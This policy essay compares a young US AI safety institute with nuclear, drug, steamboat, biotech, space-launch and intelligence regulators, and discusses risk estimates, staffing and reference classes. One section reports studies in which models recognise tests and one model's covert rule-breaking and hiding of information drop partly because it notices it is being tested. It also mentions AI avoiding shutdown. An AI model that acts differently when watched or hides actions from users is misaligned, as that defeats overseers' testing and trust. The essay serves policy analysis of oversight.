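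The drug seems to triple the risk, from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent. But with so few strokes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a decrease of 0.3 percentage points to an increase of 1.9. The drug might be harmless, or it might cause nearly two extra strokes a year for every 100 patients. Levin and Soukup warn against treating a statistically insignificant difference as evidence of safety.

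Trials can miss a rare harm. If a drug harms a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* patients is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the rule of three. For a long-term drug that treats a condition that isn't life-threatening, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends giving the drug to 1,500 people before approval. If none of them suffers a particular harm, the true rate could, by this rule, still be as high as 1 in 500, or 2,000 cases among a million patients. The FDA accepts that some risks will become apparent only after approval.

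So these regulators live with a good deal of uncertainty. They do, however, know roughly which events to count.

### Where an AI event tree runs out of numbers

To assess the risk that a criminal group shuts down a power company with a model's help, an analyst would estimate how often such groups try, how often the model's safeguards fail to stop them, and how often the model's help turns a failed attack into a successful one. If, to use invented numbers, there are between 1 and 10 attempts a year and each of the other two figures is between 1 and 10 per cent, the model causes a successful attack somewhere between once in 10,000 years and once in 10 years. Multiplying three estimates that are each uncertain by a factor of ten gives an answer that is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

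Cyberattacks are one of the easier harms to assess, because companies have records of past attacks. For an engineered pandemic that a model made possible, or a model that permanently escaped human control, most of the *harm pathway* (the chain of events that leads to the damage) has never occurred. Experts also disagree about whether some of these pathways are realistic.

Attackers add a difficulty that faulty pumps and valves don't, because they search for a safeguard's weakest point. Suppose a safeguard blocks 999 out of 1,000 ways of asking for help with an attack. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, choosing one of those ways at random each time, has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, and can then tell others how to do it. The safeguard's failure rate in an ordinary test is therefore a poor guide to its failure rate against a patient attacker.

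The NRC has this problem too, since terrorists could attack a reactor. It specifies the kind of attacking force that a plant must be able to defeat, rather than relying on a probability of attack. It then stages mock attacks to see whether the guards can do it. AI companies and official testers use much the same approach when they hire people to break a model's safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

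The rule of three works only if the test cases resemble real use. A developer that ran a model a million times without seeing sabotage could put the rate of sabotage below 3 in a million, but only for situations like those tested. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, running ten million more tests won't establish how often it would sabotage real work.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. The models could tell the difference fairly well when asked, but this doesn't prove that they acted on it.

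Better evidence that they do comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information from its users. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But after the training, the model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that it was being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered that reasoning to say this was a test, and more common when they altered it to say the opposite. They couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

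The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, found that it had since become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Mature regulators have dealt with products that behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut emissions while the tests ran. The EPA passed the cars for years. The deception came out after researchers measured the emissions of some of the cars on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be to check what models do in real use, which requires access to the developer's records. An AI case could be harder to prove, though, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote cheating software that investigators could find, whereas a model may learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

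In the NRC's 2005 study, diesel generators seemed to fail somewhat more often when a plant really needed them than in tests. There were only six such failures, so the difference could easily be chance, and the analysts recommended collecting more data. A gap between tests and real use is therefore a familiar problem, but AI raises the new possibility that the gap may widen as the product improves.

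### How far apart the experts are

The first *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, said that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. More than three-quarters of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from experts who don't know the main arguments,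 though they might not accept those arguments if they heard them.

Nuclear engineers' estimates once differed even more widely. In the late 1960s they argued about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. Wellock (2021) reports in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that General Electric put the chance of an accident of this kind at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), called General Electric's figure "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". The AEC was licensing reactors throughout this argument.

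### Two decades without accepted probabilities

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes how early nuclear regulators dealt with uncertainty. In the late 1940s, an Atomic Energy Commission committee worried about the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. It couldn't say how likely an accident was, so it proposed keeping people a minimum distance from each reactor. The distance in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, or five miles for a 250,000-kilowatt reactor. The committee admitted that the rule reflected ignorance. The rule soon became unworkable even at Hanford, which was huge and remote.

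In 1953 the head of statistics for General Electric, which ran Hanford, proposed adding up the probabilities of the small faults that could lead to a disaster. The company gave up on realistic estimates within eight months. Its staff couldn't imagine all the paths to failure, and none of its statisticians or engineers understood both reactors and statistics.

The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) first large public study was *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually called WASH-740. It assumed that a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. Such an accident could cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. After polling experts, the AEC suggested a probability of about one in a million per reactor each year, but conceded that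 "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". Some of the experts refused to give any number because they thought doing so would encourage the belief that the probability could be estimated.

Reactors had grown by the time of a 1965 update, and the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new, higher worst case as 45,000 deaths. The AEC tried to put this in context with probabilities. One estimate, based on limited operating data, showed only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. Wellock says regulators concluded that the estimates were useless, and the AEC didn't publish the update.

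The AEC made designers choose a set of credible accidents, such as a large broken pipe, and show that the plant could withstand each one, rather than calculate probabilities. It added generous safety margins and several layers of protection. In 1966 experts realised that a melted core in the new, larger reactors might breach the containment building, which seriously weakened even this reasoning. The AEC responded by relying more on emergency cooling, and it continued to license reactors.

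### The Reactor Safety Study

By the early 1970s a senator was demanding the unpublished update, and the AEC promised a new study instead. When Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, the MIT nuclear engineer who would lead it, he wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" but they went ahead with it.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor each year, and estimated that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. The worst accident it reported would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, with a chance of about one in a billion. In 1957, WASH-740 had estimated a similar worst case of 3,400 deaths, for a much smaller reactor. The 1975 estimate was more reassuring because it gave the worst case a very low probability.

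American reactors of this type had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only a rate above about one meltdown per 67 reactor-years, and the study's estimate was 300 times lower than that. The rest of the confidence came from event trees, fault trees and records of how often pumps, valves and operators failed.

Critics attacked the study so fiercely that the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Bartel reports that the group praised the fault trees and recommended that regulators use the method. But it found that the study had considerably understated its uncertainty, looked at only two reactors, and dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The executive summary compared the risks of reactors with those of meteorites and claimed far more than the analysis supported. The NRC now says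 the summary presented its low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". In the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis called the study the best single source on nuclear safety, but said it "isn't up to the mark".

However, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on the electricity industry's own reviews, argued that the risk estimates were probably too high, and that any underestimate was by a factor of four at most.

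The NRC withdrew its support for the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, the core at Three Mile Island melted after a small loss of cooling water. The study had warned that small leaks were more dangerous than people thought, though it hadn't foreseen operators turning off pumps they needed. The accident restored much of the study's reputation. American power reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, with one badly melted core of the type the study covered. At the estimated rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number is about 0.2, so a single melt is a little unlikely but does little to refute the estimate.

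Disagreement about AI's accident probabilities is a weak reason to exclude it from the class, because the NRC's predecessor had no accepted probabilities for reactors either. But nuclear regulators had two advantages. They knew how much radioactive material a reactor contained, so they could calculate a worst case from physics and weather. They also knew that a large release could happen only if the fuel melted, and engineers knew what made it melt. Nobody has found a similar event that every serious AI accident must involve, or a good way to put an upper bound on the harm AI could cause.

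### Borrowing the methods

One borrowed idea is the *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely a given harm may be. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of a successful biological attack by more than some fraction of a percentage point.

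Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, like risk thresholds because they make a company decide what risk it will accept before it has a finished model to sell. But they consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to settle a decision. They suggest relying mainly on *capability thresholds*, which say what a model may be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards, and using risk thresholds to help set them. Testers are much better at measuring whether a model can find software flaws, for instance, than at estimating how many attacks will follow. The AEC took a similar approach when it required plants to withstand a list of credible accidents. Both approaches may leave out the accident that happens.

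Koessler and colleagues also worry that a risk threshold would encourage companies to produce low estimates. General Electric's estimate of one in 400 trillion is some evidence that it might. They think governments have the most legitimate claim to set the limits. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that governments commonly set them for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, whereas AI has relied mainly on companies governing themselves.

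A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and support this with test results and an account of how hard the testers tried. If the model can carry one out, the developer has to argue that its safeguards would stop an attacker. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, accept that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than that of a nuclear one, but they think better catalogues of AI risks now make it easier to adapt nuclear safety cases to AI.

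A safety case can use measured pass rates for some claims and expert judgement for others, without producing an overall probability. It also exposes assumptions that a reviewer can challenge, such as the assumption that the model didn't recognise the tests. But a weak argument can look impressive in this form. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found the aircraft's safety case riddled with errors, largely because the people preparing it already assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. Kierans and colleagues draw a similar warning from Japan before the Fukushima accident, where formal compliance let organisations overlook uncomfortable facts.

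*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) borrows the most from the NRC. Its assessors search systematically for hazards, trace causes forwards to possible harms and harms backwards to possible causes, and record their reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook. They can also put numbers on likelihood and severity, but for harms that have never happened they have to rely mostly on judgement, because they have no equivalent of the NRC's records of generator failures. Two teams may well produce very different overall risk estimates. The method is more useful for identifying which step they disagree about, so that someone can design an experiment to test it.

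### What uncertainty does to staffing

According to the NRC, a regulator with an uncertain risk estimate can maintain safety by demanding wider safety margins or by reducing the uncertainty through research. Wider margins mostly cost the industry money, while research requires staff who understand the technology.

The Reactor Safety Study gives some idea of how many researchers this work needs. It took 70 person-years over three years, or about 23 people working full time. It cost around $4 million, perhaps $25 million in today's money. That is about $8 million a year, more than half of CAISI's annual budget, for one study of one type of accident. The AEC had first planned to spend $200,000 and use a few of its own regulatory staff. According to Wellock, they made no progress because they had dozens of licence applications to deal with. An AI agency responsible for both research and reviews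 would need researchers who were protected from reassignment whenever a new model arrived.

It would also need people who could check the developers' estimates. General Electric knew far more about its reactors than the AEC did, and outside advisers urged the regulators to learn to model accidents for themselves.

Routine inspectors would be less useful for AI than they are for nuclear power. An NRC inspector can concentrate on the emergency generators because risk assessments show how much a plant's safety depends on them. In the 2005 study, doubling the generators' assumed failure rates nearly tripled the estimated frequency of core damage from a blackout. An AI inspector could usefully check whether a developer locks up its model weights and reports its incidents, but nobody can yet say how much each check reduces the chance of a catastrophe. It would therefore be a mistake to copy the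 NRC's ratio of inspectors to researchers, even if the NRC's total staff were a fair benchmark.

The uncertainty is a bigger problem for the benchmark argument's premise that frontier AI is at least as hazardous as the older industries. Suppose that an AI disaster would kill a million people. If the chance is 1 in 100 a year, the average is 10,000 deaths a year, far more than American aviation causes, but if it is one in a million, the average is one death a year, fewer than lightning causes. A government that gave both estimates equal weight would plan for about 5,000 deaths a year, so uncertainty is a poor reason for ignoring the danger. But averaging gives the most influence to whoever gives the highest estimate, and Hanauer's complaint about fake probabilities applies to high estimates as much as to low ones. For now, the claim that AI is as hazardous as nuclear power depends on a judgement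 about which experts to believe.

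## Are young regulators a fairer comparison?

Someone who believes that frontier AI is as hazardous as nuclear power may still think it unfair to compare CAISI with the NRC. The NRC inherited a large staff from the AEC and has had half a century to build on it, while CAISI started almost from nothing three years ago. No government could find 3,000 competent AI examiners that fast, so part of the gap only reflects the agencies' ages. A natural alternative is to compare CAISI with other agencies when they were three years old.

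### What counts as the same age

Matching agencies by age is hard. The FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation, which licenses private rocket launches, is a convenient test case because its history is short. Congress authorised the licensing in 1984, according to the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, and the first licensed launch followed in 1989.

| What has to match | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Matching year | The space office in that year |
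|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the agency began | 3 (CAISI, 2023) | 1987 | No licensed launches yet |
| Years since the first federal licensing law | No such law | Before 1984 | Didn't exist |
| Years since first commercial use | 4 (ChatGPT, 2022) | 1993 | A handful of launches a year |
| Number of leading companies | About 6 | 2025 | 160 staff, 205 launches and reentries |
| Hazard | Disputed, possibly catastrophic | None | – |

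The matches range from no office to an office of 160 people. They also depend on the starting dates. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to a large language model, would move the third match from 1993 to 1995.

No year of FAA launch regulation matches frontier AI in hazard, at least for anyone worried about catastrophe. FAA rules allow a launch only if the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public is at most 1 per 10,000 launches. If all 205 operations in 2025 had run at that limit, and every year were like 2025, about one bystander would be killed or seriously injured every 50 years.

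Comparing agencies of the same age is the right way to judge whether officials have built one at a reasonable pace, but a poor way to judge whether the public has enough protection. The capacity a regulator needs depends on the hazard, its workload, its legal duties and the available knowledge, and a recent start mainly affects the last of these. A three-year-old agency needs as many competent people as a thirty-year-old one with the same job, and will have more trouble finding them.

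### Steamboat inspection

American steamboats carried paying passengers from 1807, and their boilers exploded often. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within its state. Congress passed a law in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes that law as the first federal safety regulation.

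The inspection system was weak. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only pay was the $5 a boat's owner gave them for each inspection. The law set no standard for a safe boiler. Inspectors sometimes didn't examine the boilers at all, and when they did, they usually just looked at them, which was nearly useless without a pressure test.

The Act of 1852 created an agency, the Steamboat Inspection Service. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, and each district had its own hull and boiler inspectors, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*. The government now paid for the inspections. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could order repairs at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. A passenger steamboat that didn't comply couldn't get its papers.

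The death counts below cover passengers and crew killed by boiler explosions on the Mississippi and its tributaries. They are the yearly rates from Langlois and colleagues multiplied by their traffic estimates.

| Period | Federal law | Deaths a year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | None until July 1838 | 92 | 246 |
| 1839–52 | 1838 Act | 111 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 1852 Act | 72 | 28 |

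Deaths per mile fell by more than 60 per cent after the 1838 Act, but travel was already getting safer before it passed. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found no effect of the Act. Boilers and their fittings were improving anyway. For example, a new kind of pump let crews keep feeding water to the boilers while a boat was at the dock, where most explosions happened.

The 1852 Act did reduce explosions. In 1853 explosions per mile were 77 per cent below the earlier trend. By 1860 the gap had shrunk to 42 per cent, because the trend itself was falling. These percentages depend on projecting the old trend forward, and death counts vary too. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply 238 deaths on the western rivers in 1852, while the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 across the country in the eight months before the Act.

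A young agency's first results can also mislead. A man who had helped to pass the law boasted in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that not one passenger had died on these rivers since it took effect. Explosions there killed only 10 people in 1853, but 114 in 1854.

The closest thing to CAISI in this history may be a research project from the early 1830s, when the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded. Its team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water inside turned into hydrogen and ignited. Langlois and colleagues suggest that research like this may have saved more lives than the rules did. If so, a testing office with no powers can be very useful. But few people on the rivers read the report, which had a separate printing of only 500 copies. The Patent Office reprinted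 long extracts in 10,000 copies in 1849, more than a decade after the experiments ended.

The new service also had failures. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) recounts how working engineers fought the Evans safety guard, a device the Treasury had introduced. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded with Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,000 people.

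### Recombinant DNA

Steamboats had killed people for decades before Congress set up an effective regulator. Recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms, had rules within about four years of the first experiments and before any accident.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. In 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk.

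The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to a sealed facility. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH banned a few experiments, such as copying the genes for the deadliest toxins.

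NIH ran all this with a small office and an advisory committee, and left much of the day-to-day checking to committees at the universities. Its main sanction was to withdraw a laboratory's funding. Private companies didn't have to comply, and bills in Congress that would have covered them failed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, however, made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city.

NIH soon relaxed the rules, at the end of 1978 and several times after that, until most experiments needed no advance approval. It did so partly because researchers had tested the original fear directly. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself.

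This kind of laboratory work has caused no epidemic or known public injury. That could mean that the guidelines were good or that the danger was small. The second explanation is probably more important, since scientists have done a vast number of such experiments under the relaxed rules without the disaster people feared in 1974.

A tiny staff was enough here, but it had two advantages that CAISI lacks. Most of the laboratories depended on NIH for money, whereas frontier developers get theirs from investors and customers. A fairly simple experiment could also test the main fear, but nobody has an equivalent for loss of control, and the 2026 tests of Anthropic's Mythos model changed officials' minds about AI by making them more worried.

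The guidelines also covered only accidents in laboratories willing to follow them. The organisers at Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union later used the same techniques in a secret weapons programme.

### The FAA's commercial space office

The space office is perhaps the best match for AI among existing agencies. Anderson-Samways and colleagues ranked it in the 98th percentile in their search of federal agencies and listed it among those that seemed particularly relevant and nobody had yet studied for AI. It oversees a handful of companies whose technology is changing fast. Six companies carried out the 195 licensed launches in the 2025 fiscal year, and SpaceX accounted for 83 per cent, according to the FAA's latest forecast.

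Its workload grew sharply after 2020. The office licensed about 380 launches and reentries from 1989 to 2020, or roughly 12 a year, and 603 in the next five years. The annual count rose from 64 in 2021 to about 205 in 2025, but SatNews' *FAA Licensed Launches Decline in FY2026* (2026) reports a fall the following year.

Staffing hasn't kept up. Around 2019 Wayne Monteith, then head of the office, said that its staff had grown by 40 per cent since 2012 and its workload tenfold, as Executive Gov reported. That is about seven times as much work per person. The budget documents give these figures for recent years:

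| Fiscal year | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 160 | $42.0 million |
| 2026 | 146 | $39.6 million |
| 2027 (requested) | 181 | $56.8 million |

The office therefore lost about 9 per cent of its staff just after a year in which its workload grew by 39 per cent. GAO reports that a staff shortage has led the FAA to do some licensing inspections remotely and has limited its investigations of failed launches. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced a hiring drive for the office and proposed easing some launch rules.

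These figures somewhat overstate the strain, because one licence can now cover many launches, several versions of a rocket and more than one site. Aerospace America's *Pushing the Envelope* (2026) reports that officials and launch companies at a conference in May 2026 agreed that licensing had improved a great deal, though they still wanted more resources for the office.

The office normally has 180 days to decide on a licence application, carries out as many as 750 inspections a year, and can suspend a company's launches after a failure. From 2000 to early 2023, 50 of 433 launches went wrong, but none killed or seriously injured a member of the public, according to a GAO summary that New Space Economy (2025) reposted.

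A small office kept the public safe even though about one launch in nine failed. This worked because rockets mostly leave from the coast, officials can clear people out of the danger area, and safety systems can end a flight that goes off course. None of these protections requires knowing in advance why a rocket will fail. Regulators have no comparable way to keep people away from an AI model that millions are already using. A developer can keep a dangerous model in a secure building while testing it, but the incidents of 2026 suggest this is harder than it sounds.

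People on board have much less protection. Since 2004 Congress has barred the FAA from most regulation of their safety, so that the industry can gain experience first. Passengers only have to be told, and accept, that spaceflight is risky and that the government hasn't certified the craft. The bar was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. In 2023 the main industry groups were still asking for more time to build up shared safety knowledge and voluntary standards. The bar doesn't cover design features that have already killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to it, so this is one of the few laws that explicitly require a regulator to wait for an accident.

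An accident in 2014 showed how awkward the division is. SpaceShipTwo, a craft for space tourists, broke up on a test flight over California, killing the co-pilot, after he unlocked part of its tail too early. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the builder for not protecting the craft against a single human error. But it also found that pressure to approve permits within 120 days and the lack of a clear line between public safety and mission success had interfered with the FAA's review.

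The bar on passenger-safety rules was meant to last about eight years, and it will have lasted 23 if it ends as currently scheduled. A "learning period" for AI could easily be extended similarly, and so could the draft Great American AI Act's three-year override of state laws.

### Why matching the class isn't enough

Young regulators resemble CAISI in the two respects its defenders stress, a new technology and a small staff, and beside them CAISI's size looks fairly ordinary. But at the same age, counting from the first federal law, steamboat inspection relied on inspectors paid $5 per inspection. Explosions killed about 1,550 people on the western rivers in the fourteen years before Congress replaced those inspectors. The early FDA and the AEC's overworked regulators are no more reassuring.

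A better use of the class is to look at what the effective young regulators had. The 1852 inspectors had a pressure test and could deny passenger boats their papers. NIH controlled the grants. The space office had the power to refuse launches five years before the first licensed launch. CAISI's staffing may be normal for its age, but it is unusual in having no power over developers.

Three cases can't establish a general rule, and a worse problem is that a larger collection would tend to overrepresent agencies that survived. Those agencies keep archives, publish official histories and attract historians, so they are much easier to find than agencies that governments abandoned. In 1813 Congress created a federal vaccine agent to supply doctors with genuine cowpox, the mild infection that protects against smallpox. In 1821 the agent, James Smith, mistakenly sent smallpox material to a doctor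 in North Carolina, and about ten people died in the outbreak that followed. Congress repealed the law the next year. Someone tracing the FDA's history back from the present could easily stop at 1906 and never come across Smith.

Survivorship bias can distort comparisons between CAISI and other young agencies. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that governments set up 20 safety agencies, and after five years 12 survived and 6 of those were doing well. A researcher who finds only the survivors will conclude that half of young agencies do well, when the true figure is 30 per cent. If the abandoned agencies also had fewer staff, the researcher will overestimate the usual staffing of a young agency and so exaggerate how far CAISI falls below it.

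### When the industry grows faster

Comparing agencies at the same age suggests that a small one will become able to do its job as it grows. The Steamboat Inspection Service had a reasonable chance of this. The basic design of the western steamboat engine had settled by the end of the 1830s, so inspectors in 1852 were learning about a fairly stable machine. Growth had also slowed, with steamboat tonnage on the western rivers rising by only 29 per cent in the eight years after 1852, after nearly tripling in the eight years before the 1838 Act.

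Frontier AI is growing much faster than that, and its designs haven't settled. If the oversight work doubled every year while the agency's staff doubled every three years, the agency would fall further behind even as it gained experience. Each official would have four times as much work after three years and sixteen times as much after six.

A government can avoid this by hiring for the workload it expects, but it needs a reliable forecast to do so. In 2019, GAO urged the space office to work on longer-term workload projections. In its 2026 forecast, the FAA expects between 282 and 507 launches and reentries in 2036. Yet *FAA Seeks Input on New Spaceports, Launch Airspace Corridors* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the agency expects the number to reach 10,000 a year over the next decade. At 2025's ratio of staff to operations, the office would need about 220 people for 282 operations and 7,800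 for 10,000.

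## Are intelligence agencies a better comparison?

Governments already employ thousands of people to forecast dangers, many of them in intelligence agencies. These agencies gather information, much of it secret, and tell political and military leaders what it means. The American ones include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. Britain's counterpart to the NSA is GCHQ. None of these agencies is a regulator, which makes them an odd reference class, but parts of their work are closer to AI oversight than anything the FAA does.

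### A few secretive targets

An analyst who follows a foreign missile programme has to judge, from fragments of evidence, what a small number of secretive people can do and intend to do. Officials who oversee frontier AI are in a similar position. They must follow about six developers at home and several more in China, and each keeps its best models and methods to itself.

Capabilities are usually easier to judge than intentions. In September 1962, American analysts knew that the Soviet Union was shipping weapons to Cuba and that it could send nuclear missiles. They judged that it probably wouldn't, because it had never placed such missiles outside its own territory. A spy plane photographed the missile sites the following month. AI testers face a similar problem. They can measure fairly well whether a model can break into a computer network, but if the model can recognise a test, they can't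 measure how it will behave in real work. They also can't tell from any test how a developer plans to use a model internally.

*Strategic warning* means telling leaders about a major danger early enough for them to act. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, published by the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) wants CAISI to do something like this for AI. He argues that a small office tracking the growth of computing power could have predicted AI's energy shortage years in advance. He also argues that only the federal government can fully assess AI systems for abilities that affect national security and coordinate secret threat assessments across agencies. An agency could do all of this work without the power to issue licenses.

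### How people judge warnings

A successful warning can look wrong, because if leaders act on it and the attacker gives up, nobody can prove that the attack was coming. A forecaster who gives an event a 10 per cent chance hasn't made a mistake if it happens, since events given that chance should happen one time in ten.

Researchers can overcome this when they have many forecasts. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts were very good at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and were somewhat less confident than their record justified. But surprise attacks are too rare to study on that scale, and AI catastrophes even more so, so most of what people know about strategic warning comes from inquiries into a few famous failures.

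Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of intelligence failure. In the autumn of 1941, American codebreakers read a message asking Japan's consulate in Honolulu to report where ships were moored in the harbour. After the attack in December, its meaning seemed obvious. At the time it was one message among many, and Japan was asking for reports on other ports too. Wohlstetter called the useful evidence "signals" and the rest "noise", and argued that the Americans had collected the signals but failed to pick them out. Secrecy made this harder, because officials in Washington showed the decoded messages to very few people to avoid revealing that they had broken the code. The commanders in Hawaii never saw the message about the harbour.

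Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence had plenty of evidence that both countries were massing troops. Its analysts believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel, and they explained the troop movements as exercises. Israel had also gone on a costly alert that spring, and no attack had come.

False alarms would also be a serious problem for an AI warning office. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it tests 24 models a year and that 1 in 100 is dangerous. Its tests catch 90 per cent of the dangerous models but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the safe ones. Over ten years, the office would issue about two correct warnings and 24 false ones. Leaders who had already received a dozen false warnings might well ignore the first correct one.

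American intelligence agencies have erred in both directions on Iraq's nuclear programme. They underestimated it before the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2002 they wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding it, partly because Iraq had bought aluminium tubes that the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department's specialists correctly judged that the tubes were unsuitable for this and probably meant for rockets, but the CIA's view prevailed. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which has only a few hundred staff, doubted that the evidence showed a nuclear weapons programme at all. A small office with the right expertise can therefore judge better than a much larger agency and still be overruled.

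In an influential 1978 article, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the leaders who received the intelligence usually made the worst mistakes, analysts less often, and the people who collected it seldom. If that also holds for AI, hiring more testers will help less than one might hope. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's models days before the June ban, with little effect.

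One of the remedies is easy to adopt. In 1951, an American estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. American intelligence agencies now tie words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. An AI testing office could do the same, which would at least help readers tell a weak warning from a strong one.

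### The NSA and the June order

The American government has given the NSA a central part in AI testing. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the NSA's director decide which models do well enough on secret hacking tests to count as "covered frontier models". The order requires only consultation with the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, on the design of the tests.

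Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, commented on the order line by line in *Noteworthy* (2026). Daniel Remler accepted that the NSA has the technical skill but couldn't see why it should make these decisions instead of CAISI. He worried that putting an intelligence agency in charge might deter allies considering American technology. James Sanders pointed out that the tests cover hacking but not biological weapons. He also noted that the order doesn't cover models developers use only internally, and so might encourage them to keep more of their models in-house.

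Allies have some reason to be wary. In 2006, CAISI's parent institute published a standard that the NSA had helped write for generating the random numbers used in encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the NSA had built a weakness it could exploit into one of the standard's methods, and the institute told people to stop using that method. The NSA both breaks into foreign computers and defends American ones, and these jobs can conflict. For example, a model that finds unknown software flaws would be a valuable tool for breaking into foreign computers, but it would also be a danger to American ones that the NSA would need to contain.

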